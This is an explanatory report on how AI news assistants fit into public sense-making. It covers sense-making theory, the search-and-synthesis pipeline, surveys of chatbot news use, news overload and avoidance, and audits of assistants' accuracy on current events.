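# AI assistants and public understanding of the news during information overload

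## What public sense-making is and how AI assistants enter it

Public sense-making is how people together work out what is happening, what it means and what to do while facts are still emerging. People do this after an earthquake or a bank failure, for example, or during a disputed vote count. They have long relied on newspapers, broadcasts and one another, and more recently on search engines and social media. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a growing minority has also asked AI assistants, or chatbots, about the news. These programs run on large language models, which are systems that generate text by predicting what comes next. The assistants answer in ordinary language, often after searching the web.

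AI assistants arrived when many people already faced more news than they could follow, and some had stopped trying. A program that finds, condenses and explains the news on request has obvious appeal for them. It can also misreport an event, leave out why it mattered, or give millions of people the same partial account. Weighing these possibilities requires a clear idea of what it means to understand the news, a question researchers were studying long before chatbots.

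### Where the idea comes from

Karl Weick (1936–2026), an organisational psychologist at the University of Michigan, studied how people act when their situation is unclear. *Organizing and the process of sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) describes sense-making as putting circumstances into words so that people can grasp the situation and act on it. *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing* (Weick, 2020) presents it as a loop from flux, the raw stream of events, to hunches, then words, then actions, which change the flux. For example, residents smell smoke, guess that there is a fire, say "it's the chemical plant" and drive away, causing a traffic jam that they must also make sense of.

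Weick's *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995) lists seven properties of sensemaking. One is that it is social. Another is that it depends more on plausibility than on accuracy, because people in the middle of an event can rarely tell which of their impressions will prove correct.

The communication scholar Brenda Dervin began with the individual. *An Overview of Sense-Making Research* (Dervin, 1983) models sense-making as situations, gaps and uses. A person in some situation meets a gap, a question that stops them from moving on, and looks for something to bridge it. Her interviewers took people such as cancer patients and blood donors through an experience, asking what they had needed to find out at each step. On this view, the same evacuation map can be information to one resident and clutter to another. Dervin also wrote of "circling reality", in which people get a steadier picture by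 collecting observations that many others made from different places and at different times.

Researchers in crisis informatics, the study of how people use digital media in disasters, applied the idea of sense-making to the public at large. In *Could This Be True?*, Starbird, Spiro and colleagues (2016) draw on the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, who treated rumour as collective problem-solving, in which people pool what information they have when official information is late or thin. A rumour in this sense is an unverified story that may turn out to be true. The team coded tweets about six rumours from the Boston Marathon bombings of 2013 and the Sydney café siege of 2014, and marked every tweet that voiced doubt. The share of tweets voicing doubt ranged from 2% for one rumour to 43% for another. People hedged, asked open questions, suggested theories and challenged each other's sources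 in public, where somebody who knew better could reply.

In *Rumors Have Rules*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Emma Spiro and Kate Starbird revisit a 1946 "basic law of rumor" that a rumour's strength is proportional to its importance to the listener multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence. Because the two multiply, a rumour should not spread if it matters to nobody or if the evidence is clear. Their example comes from Washington state in 1954, when people found pits in their car windscreens and some blamed fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. The pits were real, but people had never looked at their windscreens so closely before.

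That case depends on what researchers call a frame, the story or other structure into which a person fits the facts. Starbird now gives frames as much weight as facts. In a keynote reported by Pistorius (2026) in *From online rumors to participatory disinformation*, she said that people are misled by false evidence, but "they’re also misled through faulty frames." *Misleading Ourselves* (Prochaska, Vera and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from Maricopa County, Arizona, in the 2020 election. Voters saw Sharpie pens bleed through their ballots, and many took it for a plot against conservative voters. Officials had designed the ballots for those pens, and the bleed-through cancelled no votes. An assistant asked whether the ink bled through could truthfully answer yes without correcting the mistaken belief in a plot.

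### Facts, opinions, trust, and a hard case

Sense-making differs from having an opinion, because a person can cheer a ceasefire without knowing its terms. It also differs from trusting the media, since a reader may distrust every newspaper and still piece together a sound account from several of them. Making sense of an event is harder to distinguish from knowing the facts about it.

On the second day of an imaginary flood, one person can recite every figure the authorities have issued (41 dead, 212 injured, 3,000 in shelters) but cannot say what changed overnight. Another wrongly believes that 60 people have died, but he knows that the upper dam has cracked, that engineers are lowering the reservoir, and that the evacuation zone now includes his street. Only the second person understands the flood. In Dervin's terms, he has bridged the gap that mattered to him, and in Weick's, he has an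 account he can act on.

*The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) shows why accuracy matters in sense-making. In August 1949 a crew of smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute in, landed near a fire in Mann Gulch, Montana. They expected a "10:00 fire", one they could surround by ten the next morning. Small signs seemed to confirm this, as their leaders ate supper and one man took photographs. Then the fire crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead of them. The foreman lit a second fire, lay down in its ashes and told the others to join him. By then the order made no sense to them, and they ran. Thirteen men died. The crew's shared account of the fire had been plausible, but it was wrong about the danger they were in.

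The man in the flood is well off only because his mistake is about the death toll. If he had misheard which bank of the river the order covered, that one mistake would have been enough to put him in danger. People understand an event well when they have the right facts to explain it and decide what to do next, and when they can revise their account as new facts arrive. Sally Maitlis, an organisational scholar at Oxford, made the second point to Butcher, who wrote about Weick's legacy for the Academy of Management this year. She said people need plausible accounts to keep acting, but the first plausible story is comforting and can stop them from noticing what does not fit. Firefighters now plan for the possibility that they have misread a fire by posting lookouts and marking escape routes.

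*From the Mind's Eye of the 'User'* (Dervin, 1992) holds that people have no external standard against which to check their truths. That is hard to accept for news, since a dam, for example, has either cracked or it hasn't, and Dervin herself allows that accuracy is sometimes the proper question. But she makes a useful distinction between research that asks whether accurate information reached someone and research that asks how that person came to treat it as accurate and what they made of it. Tests that score an AI assistant's answers are the first kind of research, so they don't show whether readers understood anything.

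### From a question to an answer

Suppose someone asks an assistant at noon why the finance minister resigned that morning. The assistant's language model cannot contain the answer, because its training text ends at a certain date, the training cutoff, which is usually months in the past. An assistant that answers from the model alone may say the minister is still in office, or give a reason that would fit almost any resignation.

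Most assistants therefore search. The system first has to determine whether the question needs recent information. "This morning" is a strong cue that it does, but without such a cue the system may not search. The model then rewrites the question as one or more search queries, perhaps the minister's name with "resignation" and the date. The wording matters because, if the prime minister sacked the minister, a query about a resignation starts the search from a false premise.

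The assistant next sends the query to a search index, which returns candidate pages. An index holds only what its crawler (the program that collects pages) could reach, and many publishers block AI companies' crawlers or put their articles behind a paywall. The index may therefore lack the newspaper that broke a story but include a site that rewrote it. The candidates are then ranked, typically by how well they match the query, how recent they are and how reputable the site is. The assistant keeps a handful of pages, often only passages from them, and the rest has no influence on the answer.

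In the synthesis step, the model generates new text from the question and the passages. It may combine the motive from an eight o'clock report with the successor's name from an eleven o'clock one. Unless the model accounts for the time on each page, it gives the older report as much weight as the newer one. It also tends to write in the same even tone whether five newsrooms confirmed the motive or one anonymous post suggested it.

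Finally, the assistant attaches links to its sentences as citations. A link shows which page the assistant is crediting, but the reader has to open the page to check whether it supports the sentence. Newer assistants often repeat these steps several times, using the first results to search again, which can make up for a bad query. Auditors measure how often the whole process fails by asking assistants fixed sets of questions and scoring the answers.

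### The forms people meet

A stand-alone chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, carries out every step in the chain. Users open it on purpose, type a question and can then ask another.

AI search summaries, such as Google's AI Overviews, appear above the links on a results page without the user asking for them. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), Google turns AI Overviews off for certain news queries, particularly about breaking stories, and shows a row of articles from news outlets instead. Someone searching for the latest turn in a war therefore gets reporting, but may get a summary when searching for the background to it.

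Browser summaries condense a page the reader already has open. Because this involves no retrieval or ranking, any error comes from the condensing, and the reader can compare the summary with the original.

Phone-notification summaries are much more constrained. The phone's software condenses alerts from one or more news apps into a line on the lock screen, as Apple's iPhones began to do in 2024. The input is already a headline or two, with hardly any context, and the reader cannot ask what the line means.

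Finally, some bots, such as Grok on X, reply inside a social feed. A user tags the bot under a post, and its answer appears in the thread. This is the only one of these forms in which strangers routinely read the answer, so a single reply can settle an argument among thousands of people or mislead them all.

### How many people use assistants for news

For the Reuters Institute's *Digital news report 2026*, an annual study from the University of Oxford, the polling firm YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Ten per cent said they had used an AI chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest.

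Growth varies by country. Press Gazette (2026), a British trade publication, reports the extremes from the same survey, with use doubling in a year to 14% in South Korea and 12% in Greece but staying at 6% in the United States and 4% in Britain.

These figures cover only stand-alone chatbots, as the institute's director, Mitali Mukherjee, pointed out in the podcast *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 4* (2026). They exclude AI-written search summaries, which people widely encounter, according to an earlier six-country survey, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*. The 10% is best read as the share who deliberately go to an assistant for news. The share who encounter AI-written accounts of the news in some form is almost certainly larger.

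The way people use chatbots for news fits the older theory fairly well. Among these users, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news, 34% ask for summaries and 33% ask how reliable a source is. Follow-up questions were the most common use in 33 of the 45 markets where the Reuters Institute asked. Such a question is more or less what Dervin meant by a gap, and a printed article cannot answer it. Use also varies by country. In Taiwan and South Korea, where many people get their news from aggregators, the most common use is getting the latest news. In Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, checking a source's reliability ranks high among uses.

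Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used records of actual conversations rather than a survey. The study classified 4.30 million conversations from three public collections dating from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them. The share was 3.3% in the largest collection and 18.7% in one made up of conversations that users had chosen to share. The 3.9% figure can't be generalized to all users because none of the collections is a random sample. It also doesn't measure news use, since Zu counts benefit forms and tax questions as politics. The automatic classifier also tended to include doubtful cases.

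In 64.7% of the political messages, users sought information or explanation, and in 9.4% they argued or gave an opinion. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, American users' political messages became more opinionated and more heated, but conversations elsewhere did not.

### A test for assistants

An assistant should be judged by whether it leaves individuals, and the public together, with a better grasp of events than whatever they would otherwise have used. Measuring its error rate isn't enough, because the alternative varies. Zu suggests that requests now going to assistants might otherwise have gone to search engines, agency websites, other people "or nowhere at all." A rough answer that gets the evacuation zone right helps someone who would have asked nobody, but it may leave someone who would have read two good articles worse off. People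 who would otherwise have read good articles seem common among today's users, since the Reuters Institute found weekly use at 18% among the heaviest news consumers and 7% among people who get news once a day.

AI assistants can help individuals without helping the public as a whole. In *Centralized, Parallel, and Distributed Information Processing during Collective Sensemaking*, Krafft, Zhou and colleagues ask whether rumours develop through one central source, in separate silos, or through a web of exchanges. Private chats with an assistant seem to combine the first two patterns, since millions of separate conversations run through a handful of systems. A correct answer can reach a great many people within minutes. But while Starbird's team could count the doubts people posted on Twitter, doubts about an assistant's wrong answer stay in the chat, where nobody who knows better can reply.

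## News overload, news avoidance and whether assistants relieve them

Assistants can condense and explain the news on request, which should be most useful to people who can't keep up with it and people who have given up on it. But overload and avoidance don't always go together. Some people who avoid the news have never felt overloaded by it, and some of the most overloaded people read it all day.

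### Overload

News overload occurs when a person receives more news than they can process. The idea comes from research on organisations. *The Concept of Information Overload* (Eppler and Mengis, 2004) reviews studies from management, accounting, marketing and related fields, where a common definition of overload is having more information to process in a given time than one can process in that time. How many articles are too many therefore depends on the person and the time available. Twenty alerts in an hour may overwhelm a nurse on her break but not a retired diplomat.

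Eppler and Mengis also describe how the quality of decisions changes as information grows. Decisions improve at first, but past a certain point they get worse, as people miss things, mix up sources and spend their time sorting instead of thinking. On a graph, this forms an upside-down U. In a flood, for example, a resident with no news doesn't know about the evacuation order. One official notice would fix that, but the resident may never find the notice among 200 alerts, live blogs and neighbours' posts.

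An assistant could help a reader past the peak of the curve by reducing her load or raising her capacity. Suppose she has twenty minutes and six articles that take five minutes each. A two-minute summary of all six would reduce the load. A short explanation of who the warring factions are might raise her capacity, letting her read each article in three minutes and finish all six without losing any detail. Neither does much for a person who reads no news at all, who is at the far left of the curve and needs more information.

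Researchers can't directly observe how much news a reader can handle, so they measure perceived overload. They ask people how far they agree with statements such as "there is so much news that I can't tell what matters", and average the answers. The score measures how overloaded people feel, which may not match how much news they see. Someone who reads three stories about a war can feel more overloaded than someone who skims a hundred headlines.

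### Fatigue and the kinds of avoidance

News fatigue is weariness from following the news. It can come from the volume of news, but also from repetition or a long run of grim stories, so a person can be tired of a story that takes two minutes a day to follow. Fatigue builds up over weeks or months, whereas overload can start and end in an afternoon.

News avoidance means low or reduced news use, regardless of how people feel about the news. Skovsgaard and Andersen (2020), in *Conceptualizing News Avoidance*, define it as low news use over a continuous period and divide it by cause. Intentional avoiders dislike the news because they find it too negative, don't trust it or feel overloaded. Unintentional avoiders don't dislike the news but prefer other content, and with so much of it available they seldom come across news. According to a German Media Lab briefing, researchers also distinguish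 selective from consistent avoidance. Selective avoiders skip certain topics, outlets or times of day, while consistent avoiders take in hardly any news.

Some people are hard to classify as news avoiders or not. A retired teacher who reads two newspapers a day but has muted every mention of one war, because the pictures keep her awake, would truthfully tell a pollster that she sometimes tries to avoid the news. She isn't an avoider by Skovsgaard and Andersen's definition, since she uses a great deal of news. A delivery driver who watches football clips and hears about an election from a colleague the day after would truthfully say that he never tries to avoid the news, yet he fits their definition. An engineer who turned off her alerts and now reads one bulletin each morning has cut her intake on purpose, but she may well understand more than she did when she scrolled all day.

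The best-known measure of news avoidance is the Reuters Institute's question, "Do you find yourself actively trying to avoid news these days?" By this measure, the teacher and probably the engineer count as news avoiders, but the driver does not. Mitali Mukherjee, the institute's director, said in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that avoidance in this sense is "as much an attitude as it is a behaviour."

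Hölig, Behre and colleagues (2026), in *Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2026*, found that 72% of adults online in Germany at least occasionally try to avoid the news and 90% get news more than once a week, so at least 62% do both. They explain that active avoidance usually means ignoring particular topics or sources for a while, or staying away from the news at certain times of day.

### How common they are

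Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) found that 42% of people across 48 markets said they sometimes or often avoid the news. The figure was 29% in 2017, when the institute first asked. The institute has added countries since then, so part of the rise may come from the different mix of countries. It treats the 2026 figure as unchanged from 2025.

News avoidance varies widely between countries. In Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Turkey, at least 60% of people say they sometimes or often avoid the news. In Ireland the share rose from 41% to 47% in a year, the highest on record there, according to Dublin City University's *News avoidance at highest it has ever been in Ireland* (2026). The share who never avoid the news fell from 28% to 22%. The avoidance figures for these countries exclude people who avoid the news only "occasionally", but the German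 figure of 72% includes them.

*Americans’ Complicated Relationship With News* (Eddy, Lipka and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,560 US adults in December 2025. In the survey, 52% said they felt worn out by the amount of news there is these days, and 34% said they did not. The share who felt worn out was 57% among people under 50 and 46% among older people. When Pew asked a similar question in 2019, the age groups did not differ, so the gap appears to be new.

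At some point, six in ten Americans had reduced the amount of news they get, and two thirds had stopped using a particular source. Those figures aren't comparable with the 42%, which describes present habits. Dropping one source may also be good judgement rather than withdrawal from the news, as when someone gives up a channel that keeps misleading them.

Interest in news has also fallen. In markets where the Reuters Institute has comparable data, the share of people who are extremely or very interested in news fell from 59% in 2021 to just under 46% in 2026. The institute also groups people by how often they get news and how interested they are in it. Over the same period, its keenest group, the "news lovers", shrank from 29% to 22% of respondents, while "casual users", who typically get news once a week and care little about it, grew from 16% to 25%. Many casual users probably resemble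 the delivery driver, and a survey question about trying to avoid news will miss most people like him.

### Whether overload makes people know less

Surveys tend to find that overload, avoidance and low knowledge go together. Park's *Does Too Much News on Social Media Discourage News Seeking?* (2019) found that people who felt overloaded by news on social media were less confident that they could handle it, and that less confident people avoided it more. Van Erkel and Van Aelst's *Why Don't We Learn from Social Media?* (2021) found in a Belgian survey that people who followed the news on Facebook knew no more about politics than others and, if anything, less. Feeling overloaded helped to explain their lack of an advantage.

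Too much news may make people give up on it and so leave them ignorant, but ignorance may also make the news more overwhelming. A person who doesn't know who the parties to a conflict are needs longer to follow each report about it, so the same amount of news feels like more. One in five American adults under 30 told Pew that the news they come across is hard to understand, slightly more than in any older group. Something else, such as illness or a new baby, may also leave people both overwhelmed and badly informed. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations.

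Sudden changes in avoidance are a better clue. Avoidance rose by nine percentage points in Norway and seven in Denmark between the 2025 and 2026 surveys. The 2026 survey took place in January, as a crisis over Greenland's future escalated and Norwegian media gave extensive coverage to two scandals involving the crown princess. The Reuters Institute thinks the coverage probably contributed, which seems right because people's knowledge, habits and temperament don't change that much in a year. The rises are decent evidence that a flood of news drives people away, but they don't show what those people knew afterwards.

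People who feel overloaded by news are not necessarily ill-informed. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), a regulator, sorted 5,590 adults into seven groups by their news habits and attitudes, and its researchers interviewed 35 of them. ACMA's *News consumer segmentation* (2026) reports that even the more active groups struggle with the volume of news and the effort of checking one source against another. The keenest group, 5% of adults, spends about 30 hours a week on news. The lightest users, whom ACMA calls "sceptical passives", make up 13% of adults and spend about two hours a week. They also feel overwhelmed, but by negativity.

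### The case for relief

The argument that assistants relieve these problems depends on four claims. The first is that people avoid the news because there is too much of it, or because it is too hard to follow or too grim. The second is that assistants reduce the amount, difficulty and grimness of the news. The third is that overloaded people and news avoiders use assistants, and the fourth is that they end up better informed as a result. If any of these claims is false, the argument fails, at least for the people it is false for.

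### Why people turn away

People who say they avoid the news mostly give reasons that fit the argument. *Why 40% of people are avoiding news worldwide?* (Singh, 2026), a summary for the news app Inshorts, lists reasons from the 2025 Digital News Report. The most common, given by 39%, was that news had a bad effect on their mood. 31% felt burnt out by the amount of news, 30% said there was too much coverage of war and conflict, and 29% said there was too much coverage of politics.

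Australian figures show a similar pattern. ACMA (2026) found that 17% of adults got less news in 2025 than the year before. Of these, 43% said the news was too distressing or negative, and 38% felt overwhelmed or worn out by it. Julia Behre, a researcher on the German survey, gave similar reasons in a radio interview summarised in Leibniz-HBI's *News Fatigue* (2026). She cited mood, coverage of wars and the volume of news, and said that nearly one person in four reports this kind of fatigue.

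Gloom comes first in these lists and volume second. The most obvious thing assistants do is condense the news, which reduces its volume but doesn't make reports of events such as massacres less grim.

Other reasons for avoiding the news don't fit the argument. Almost half of Americans (48%) say most of the news they come across isn't relevant to their lives. In Australia, 31% of those who cut back said they were less interested, and bias is among the common complaints. Only people who know that they avoid the news can give reasons for it, which leaves out people like the delivery driver, who doesn't find the news too long or too sad because he seldom sees it.

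### Whether assistants make the news lighter

In October 2025, the Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, interviewed 53 people in the United States and India. The interviewees shared their screens, showed how they used a chatbot, talked through past conversations and described their other sources. CNTI's *Action, Ease & Personalization* reports that the interviewees found chatbots faster than searching or browsing, and liked the short sentences, bullet points and lack of advertisements and paywalls.

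Many of them found the news difficult to follow, complaining that stories start in the middle, with the background buried or missing. They asked chatbots who a public figure was, how another country's legal system worked or what the history of Israeli-Palestinian relations was. They could ask for a simpler or more detailed version, and some used this to explain things to their children. Several also felt able to ask questions they would not ask a person for fear of being judged. That fear also keeps people from discussing the news. In the Pew survey, 57% of Americans said a lack of knowledge had at some time stopped them from discussing it with others.

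Researchers at Northwestern University heard similar views from twenty people who use AI for news. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes the work, which Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, previewed at a panel. All twenty said they would rather use AI than go directly to a publisher, calling it more convenient, less biased and better at giving a full picture quickly. Hagar said they knew the answers were imperfect but thought the trade-off was worth it for most of what they were doing.

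Assistants probably make the news easier to follow, at least for people who already ask about it. Consistent with this, in the Reuters Institute's 2026 figures, 36% of people who use chatbots for news do so to summarise complicated stories and 30% to make news easier to understand, which is the most common use in Austria.

The evidence that assistants reduce the volume of news people take in is weaker, because people often use them to get more. The most common reason for using a chatbot for news was wanting more depth or explanation (42%), followed by speed (39%). CNTI's interviewees moved between chatbots, news sites, search engines and official sources, and none relied on chatbots alone to find out what was happening. People may spend the time an assistant saves on another story, or the assistant may become one more source to check. Neither set of interviews measured time spent on news,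 so they can't show whether the total fell.

There is hardly any research on whether assistants relieve the gloom of the news. CNTI found that people liked chatbots' upbeat, encouraging tone but rarely came to them for an emotional experience of the news. A cheerful tone may make a hard subject easier to face, but it may also make it sound less serious than it is. Researchers have measured how summaries change the tone of the articles they condense. An assistant can certainly give people control over how much grim detail they see. The teacher who muted the war could ask once a week what has changed and get the answer in five lines without pictures, which a newspaper's front page or a television bulletin can't offer her.

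### Who asks assistants about the news

The claim that news avoiders use assistants looks weakest. Weekly chatbot use is 18% among the heaviest news consumers and 7% among people who get news once a day. The Reuters Institute finds a similar gap by level of interest, with 19% of people who are extremely interested in news using chatbots for it, compared with 7% of those who are not very interested. News lovers make up 38% of the people who use chatbots for news but 22% of all respondents. The Reuters Institute describes these users as "power news consumers", who already draw on many outlets and platforms.

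Casual users, the least engaged group, are a quarter of respondents. If they used chatbots for news at the same 7% rate as once-a-day readers, they would make up less than 2% of the public and fewer than one in five of the people who use chatbots for news. Their true rate may be higher or lower.

However, these figures divide people by interest, which is a poor guide to overload. The teacher is extremely interested in the news but avoids part of it. People who follow the most stories have the most to keep up with, and many of them are presumably tired. Assistants could be relieving overload for many people who follow the news closely while doing little for those who get no news.

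Age differences also give the claim some support. Younger adults are more worn out by news than older ones in the American survey, and worldwide they are about three times as likely as the oldest group to use chatbots for it. Marianne Aubin Le Quéré, another researcher on the panel that CJR describes, argued that well-designed chatbots could eventually help younger people who feel overwhelmed by the volume and negativity of news. But these figures compare age groups, and the young people who use chatbots for news may be the keen ones, while the tired ones may be watching something else. The fatigue figures also cover only Americans, whereas the age pattern in chatbot use is a worldwide average.

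A more basic obstacle is that chatbots respond only when asked, and people who seldom think about the news have few questions about it. Pew found that 73% of Americans under 30 mostly get news because they happen to come across it. Australia's sceptical passives also come across it mainly by accident, on social media, and 38% of them had got no news in the past week. Search summaries and phone-notification summaries reach people who haven't opened a chatbot, but a search summary still requires a search, and people who are tired of the news are likely to have turned notifications off.

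The best reply is that people may ask about the news without calling it that. CNTI found that people mainly wanted chatbots to give them information they could act on. Somebody who never reads about immigration policy may still ask whether a relative's visa is safe, and get an explanation of a law that passed on Tuesday. Many people find the news irrelevant, and an answer that starts with their own problem could be a better introduction to it than a headline. Surveys that ask about "news" would miss much of this. How often it happens is unknown, though only about 4% of the conversations Zu classified touched on politics, even counting questions about benefits and taxes.

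### Whether avoiders end up knowing more

Even news avoiders who use an assistant may not learn much from it, because a short, confident answer could leave them feeling less overwhelmed but without much understanding of the news. Measuring understanding takes an experiment that tests whether people can later say what happened, why, and what is still uncertain. Existing experiments on learning from chatbots give volunteers set tasks, so they don't address avoiders' main difficulty, which is starting to follow the news at all.

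For selective avoiders, an assistant may also make avoidance more complete. A person who skips the war pages of a newspaper still sees the headlines on the way to the sport, but an assistant that answers only what she asks will show her nothing about the war until she brings it up. This keeps her calm, but it leaves her uninformed even when the subject she avoids is one she will have to vote on or one that could reach her town.

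Assistants could also widen the gap in knowledge between people who follow the news closely and people who don't. Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970), in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, argued that when more information flows into a society, people of higher social and economic status pick it up faster, so the gap between them and others grows. If assistants help everybody who uses them for news, and the heaviest readers take them up at more than twice the rate of lighter ones, the well informed will gain most. People who avoid the news would be no worse off than before, but they would fall further behind the heaviest readers.

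There is almost no direct evidence on people who avoid the news. CNTI recruited only people who used a chatbot at least weekly and followed events at least somewhat closely, which excluded anyone who had given up on the news. The Northwestern study interviewed people who already used AI for news. The Reuters Institute asked the same respondents about avoidance and chatbots, but its 2026 chapter on chatbots breaks down use by age, interest, frequency of news use and politics, not by avoidance. Publishing that breakdown would answer part of the question with little extra work, particularly if it separated people who avoid the news "often" from those who do so "occasionally".

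Testing whether assistants help people who get little news would need a trial. Researchers would have to find such people, whether they avoid news on purpose or not, give some of them an assistant for several weeks and let the rest carry on as usual, then compare how much news each group saw, how they felt about it and what they knew. An advertisement for a study about news would mostly attract people who like news. ACMA avoided this problem by drawing its interviewees from a general panel that it had already surveyed, and it spoke to five people from each of its seven groups, including sceptical passives. Its research did not cover the use of AI tools.

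## How accurate assistants are on current events

Published audits of how accurately AI assistants answer questions about the news seem to conflict. In one, journalists found significant faults in 45% of answers. In another, the best assistants answered about 95% of questions correctly. Much of the gap comes from differences in what counted as an error.

### Four kinds of error

Audits use "error" to mean four different things. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, found many of each in answers rated by journalists.

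The most obvious errors are false statements. In late May 2025, for example, Microsoft's Copilot said Francis was the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

A statement can also be unsupported, meaning the cited page doesn't back it up. When a Swiss broadcaster asked ChatGPT what China exports, the answer included many figures that were in neither of the pages it linked to. The figures may have been right, but the journalist checking them found it nearly impossible to tell.

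Answers can also have wrong or missing sources, even if all their claims are true. Gemini attributed the main points of its account of how the Los Angeles fires started to CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, but none of its five links led to CBC.

An answer can leave out context that changes its meaning. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. The researchers it cited had enough information to investigate only 29 of those events, and they found that climate change had intensified 25 of the 29.

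Some of these faults do more harm than others. Giving the wrong pope's name misinforms the reader, but a useless link attached to a true answer only keeps the reader from checking it. A single percentage covering all four faults can be high even when most of the facts are right.

### What the broadcasters' journalists found

In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reports where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies' crawlers lifted the blocks for the test. The journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant wrote them. They counted an inaccuracy as significant if it could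 materially mislead a reader.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found at least one significant issue in 45% of the assistants' answers to news questions. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. An answer could have more than one of these problems. Including minor issues, 81% of the answers had a problem.

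Gemini did far worse than the other assistants overall, but its factual accuracy was no worse. The table's last column comes from the raw counts in the study's appendix and leaves out errors in direct quotations, which the journalists rated separately.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, without quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
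| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini was weakest on quotations, with significant errors in 20% of its answers that included them. When quotation errors are counted, all four assistants had significant accuracy errors in 18% to 22% of answers, so Gemini's overall rate of 76% mostly reflects attribution problems. About 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page, and 54% credited an outlet wrongly or in a way nobody could verify. The EBU and BBC suspect this happened because the prompts asked for a particular broadcaster's reports, and Gemini named the broadcaster without linking to it. If so, people who don't ask for a particular source would see fewer of these problems.

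Errors in quotations can be hard to spot. When the BBC asked Perplexity why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, the answer contained three altered or invented quotations. The journalists could not find two of them anywhere. The third changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions", which keeps the meaning but misquotes her.

Answer quality varied widely by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war and 47% of those on the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but only 9% of those on the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. Assistants did worst on stories that changed quickly or required them to separate claims from facts, as many important stories do.

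Some journalists probably also rated answers more strictly than others. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, although all of them put the same questions to the same assistants. Part of that gap comes from chance, since each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, and from some languages having less news online for assistants to find.

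The broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their reporting, so they have a stake in the result. Hiding the assistants' names stopped the journalists from favouring one assistant, but not from judging them all too harshly. Nobody rated ordinary news articles on the same scale, so the results don't show how much worse the assistants were than those articles.

### Whether assistants had improved

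The BBC had run a similar test alone in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The share with too little context fell from 22% to 13%, and the share that confused fact with opinion fell from 12% to 3%.

Accuracy improved less, with the share of answers that had accuracy problems falling from 31% to 25%. That drop could be due to chance, since the first round had 362 answers and the second had 237. ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve on accuracy at all.

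The BBC also switched from business or paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round to free ones in the second, which should have made the second round look worse. But the broadcasters had to choose the second set of questions further ahead, so fewer of them concerned stories that were still unfolding, which should have made that round look better.

### Same-day questions

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a narrower task. For 14 days in February 2026, they collected the top stories from six BBC news services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash turned the stories into 2,100 five-option multiple-choice questions. A typical question was about one detail, such as the city hosting the second round of US-brokered talks between Ukraine and Russia. Six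 assistants with web search answered every question, usually within a day of the story's publication.

Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7% and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and the older and smaller GPT-4o mini 69.0%. The top scores are a big advance on those from an earlier benchmark of news questions, where the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024. Gemini 3 Flash may have had a slight advantage because it wrote the questions, though the researchers' checks suggest the advantage was no more than about a percentage point.

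The questions were multiple choice with five options, which made them easier. Even without web search, the assistants answered 51–61% of the American and Canadian questions correctly, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. Many of the questions covered developments in ongoing stories, so a model could often infer the most likely answer.

To see how much the options helped, the team asked one day's questions, from 6 April 2026, with and without them. Accuracy was 86.9% with the options and about 70% without. GPT-4o mini lost 22 percentage points, Grok 4 lost 13 and Gemini 3 Pro lost 11. If those losses also apply to the February scores, the best assistants would get a little over 80% right in free response. That is a better guide than 95% to the accuracy people get, since they ask about the news without five answers to choose from.

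### Where the wrong answers came from

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. Over 70% were retrieval errors. In 38.8% of the wrong answers, the search had turned up nothing useful, often because the question was about a village or a little-known official. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right subject but with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but assistants answered from English shipping reports that gave 10–12%.

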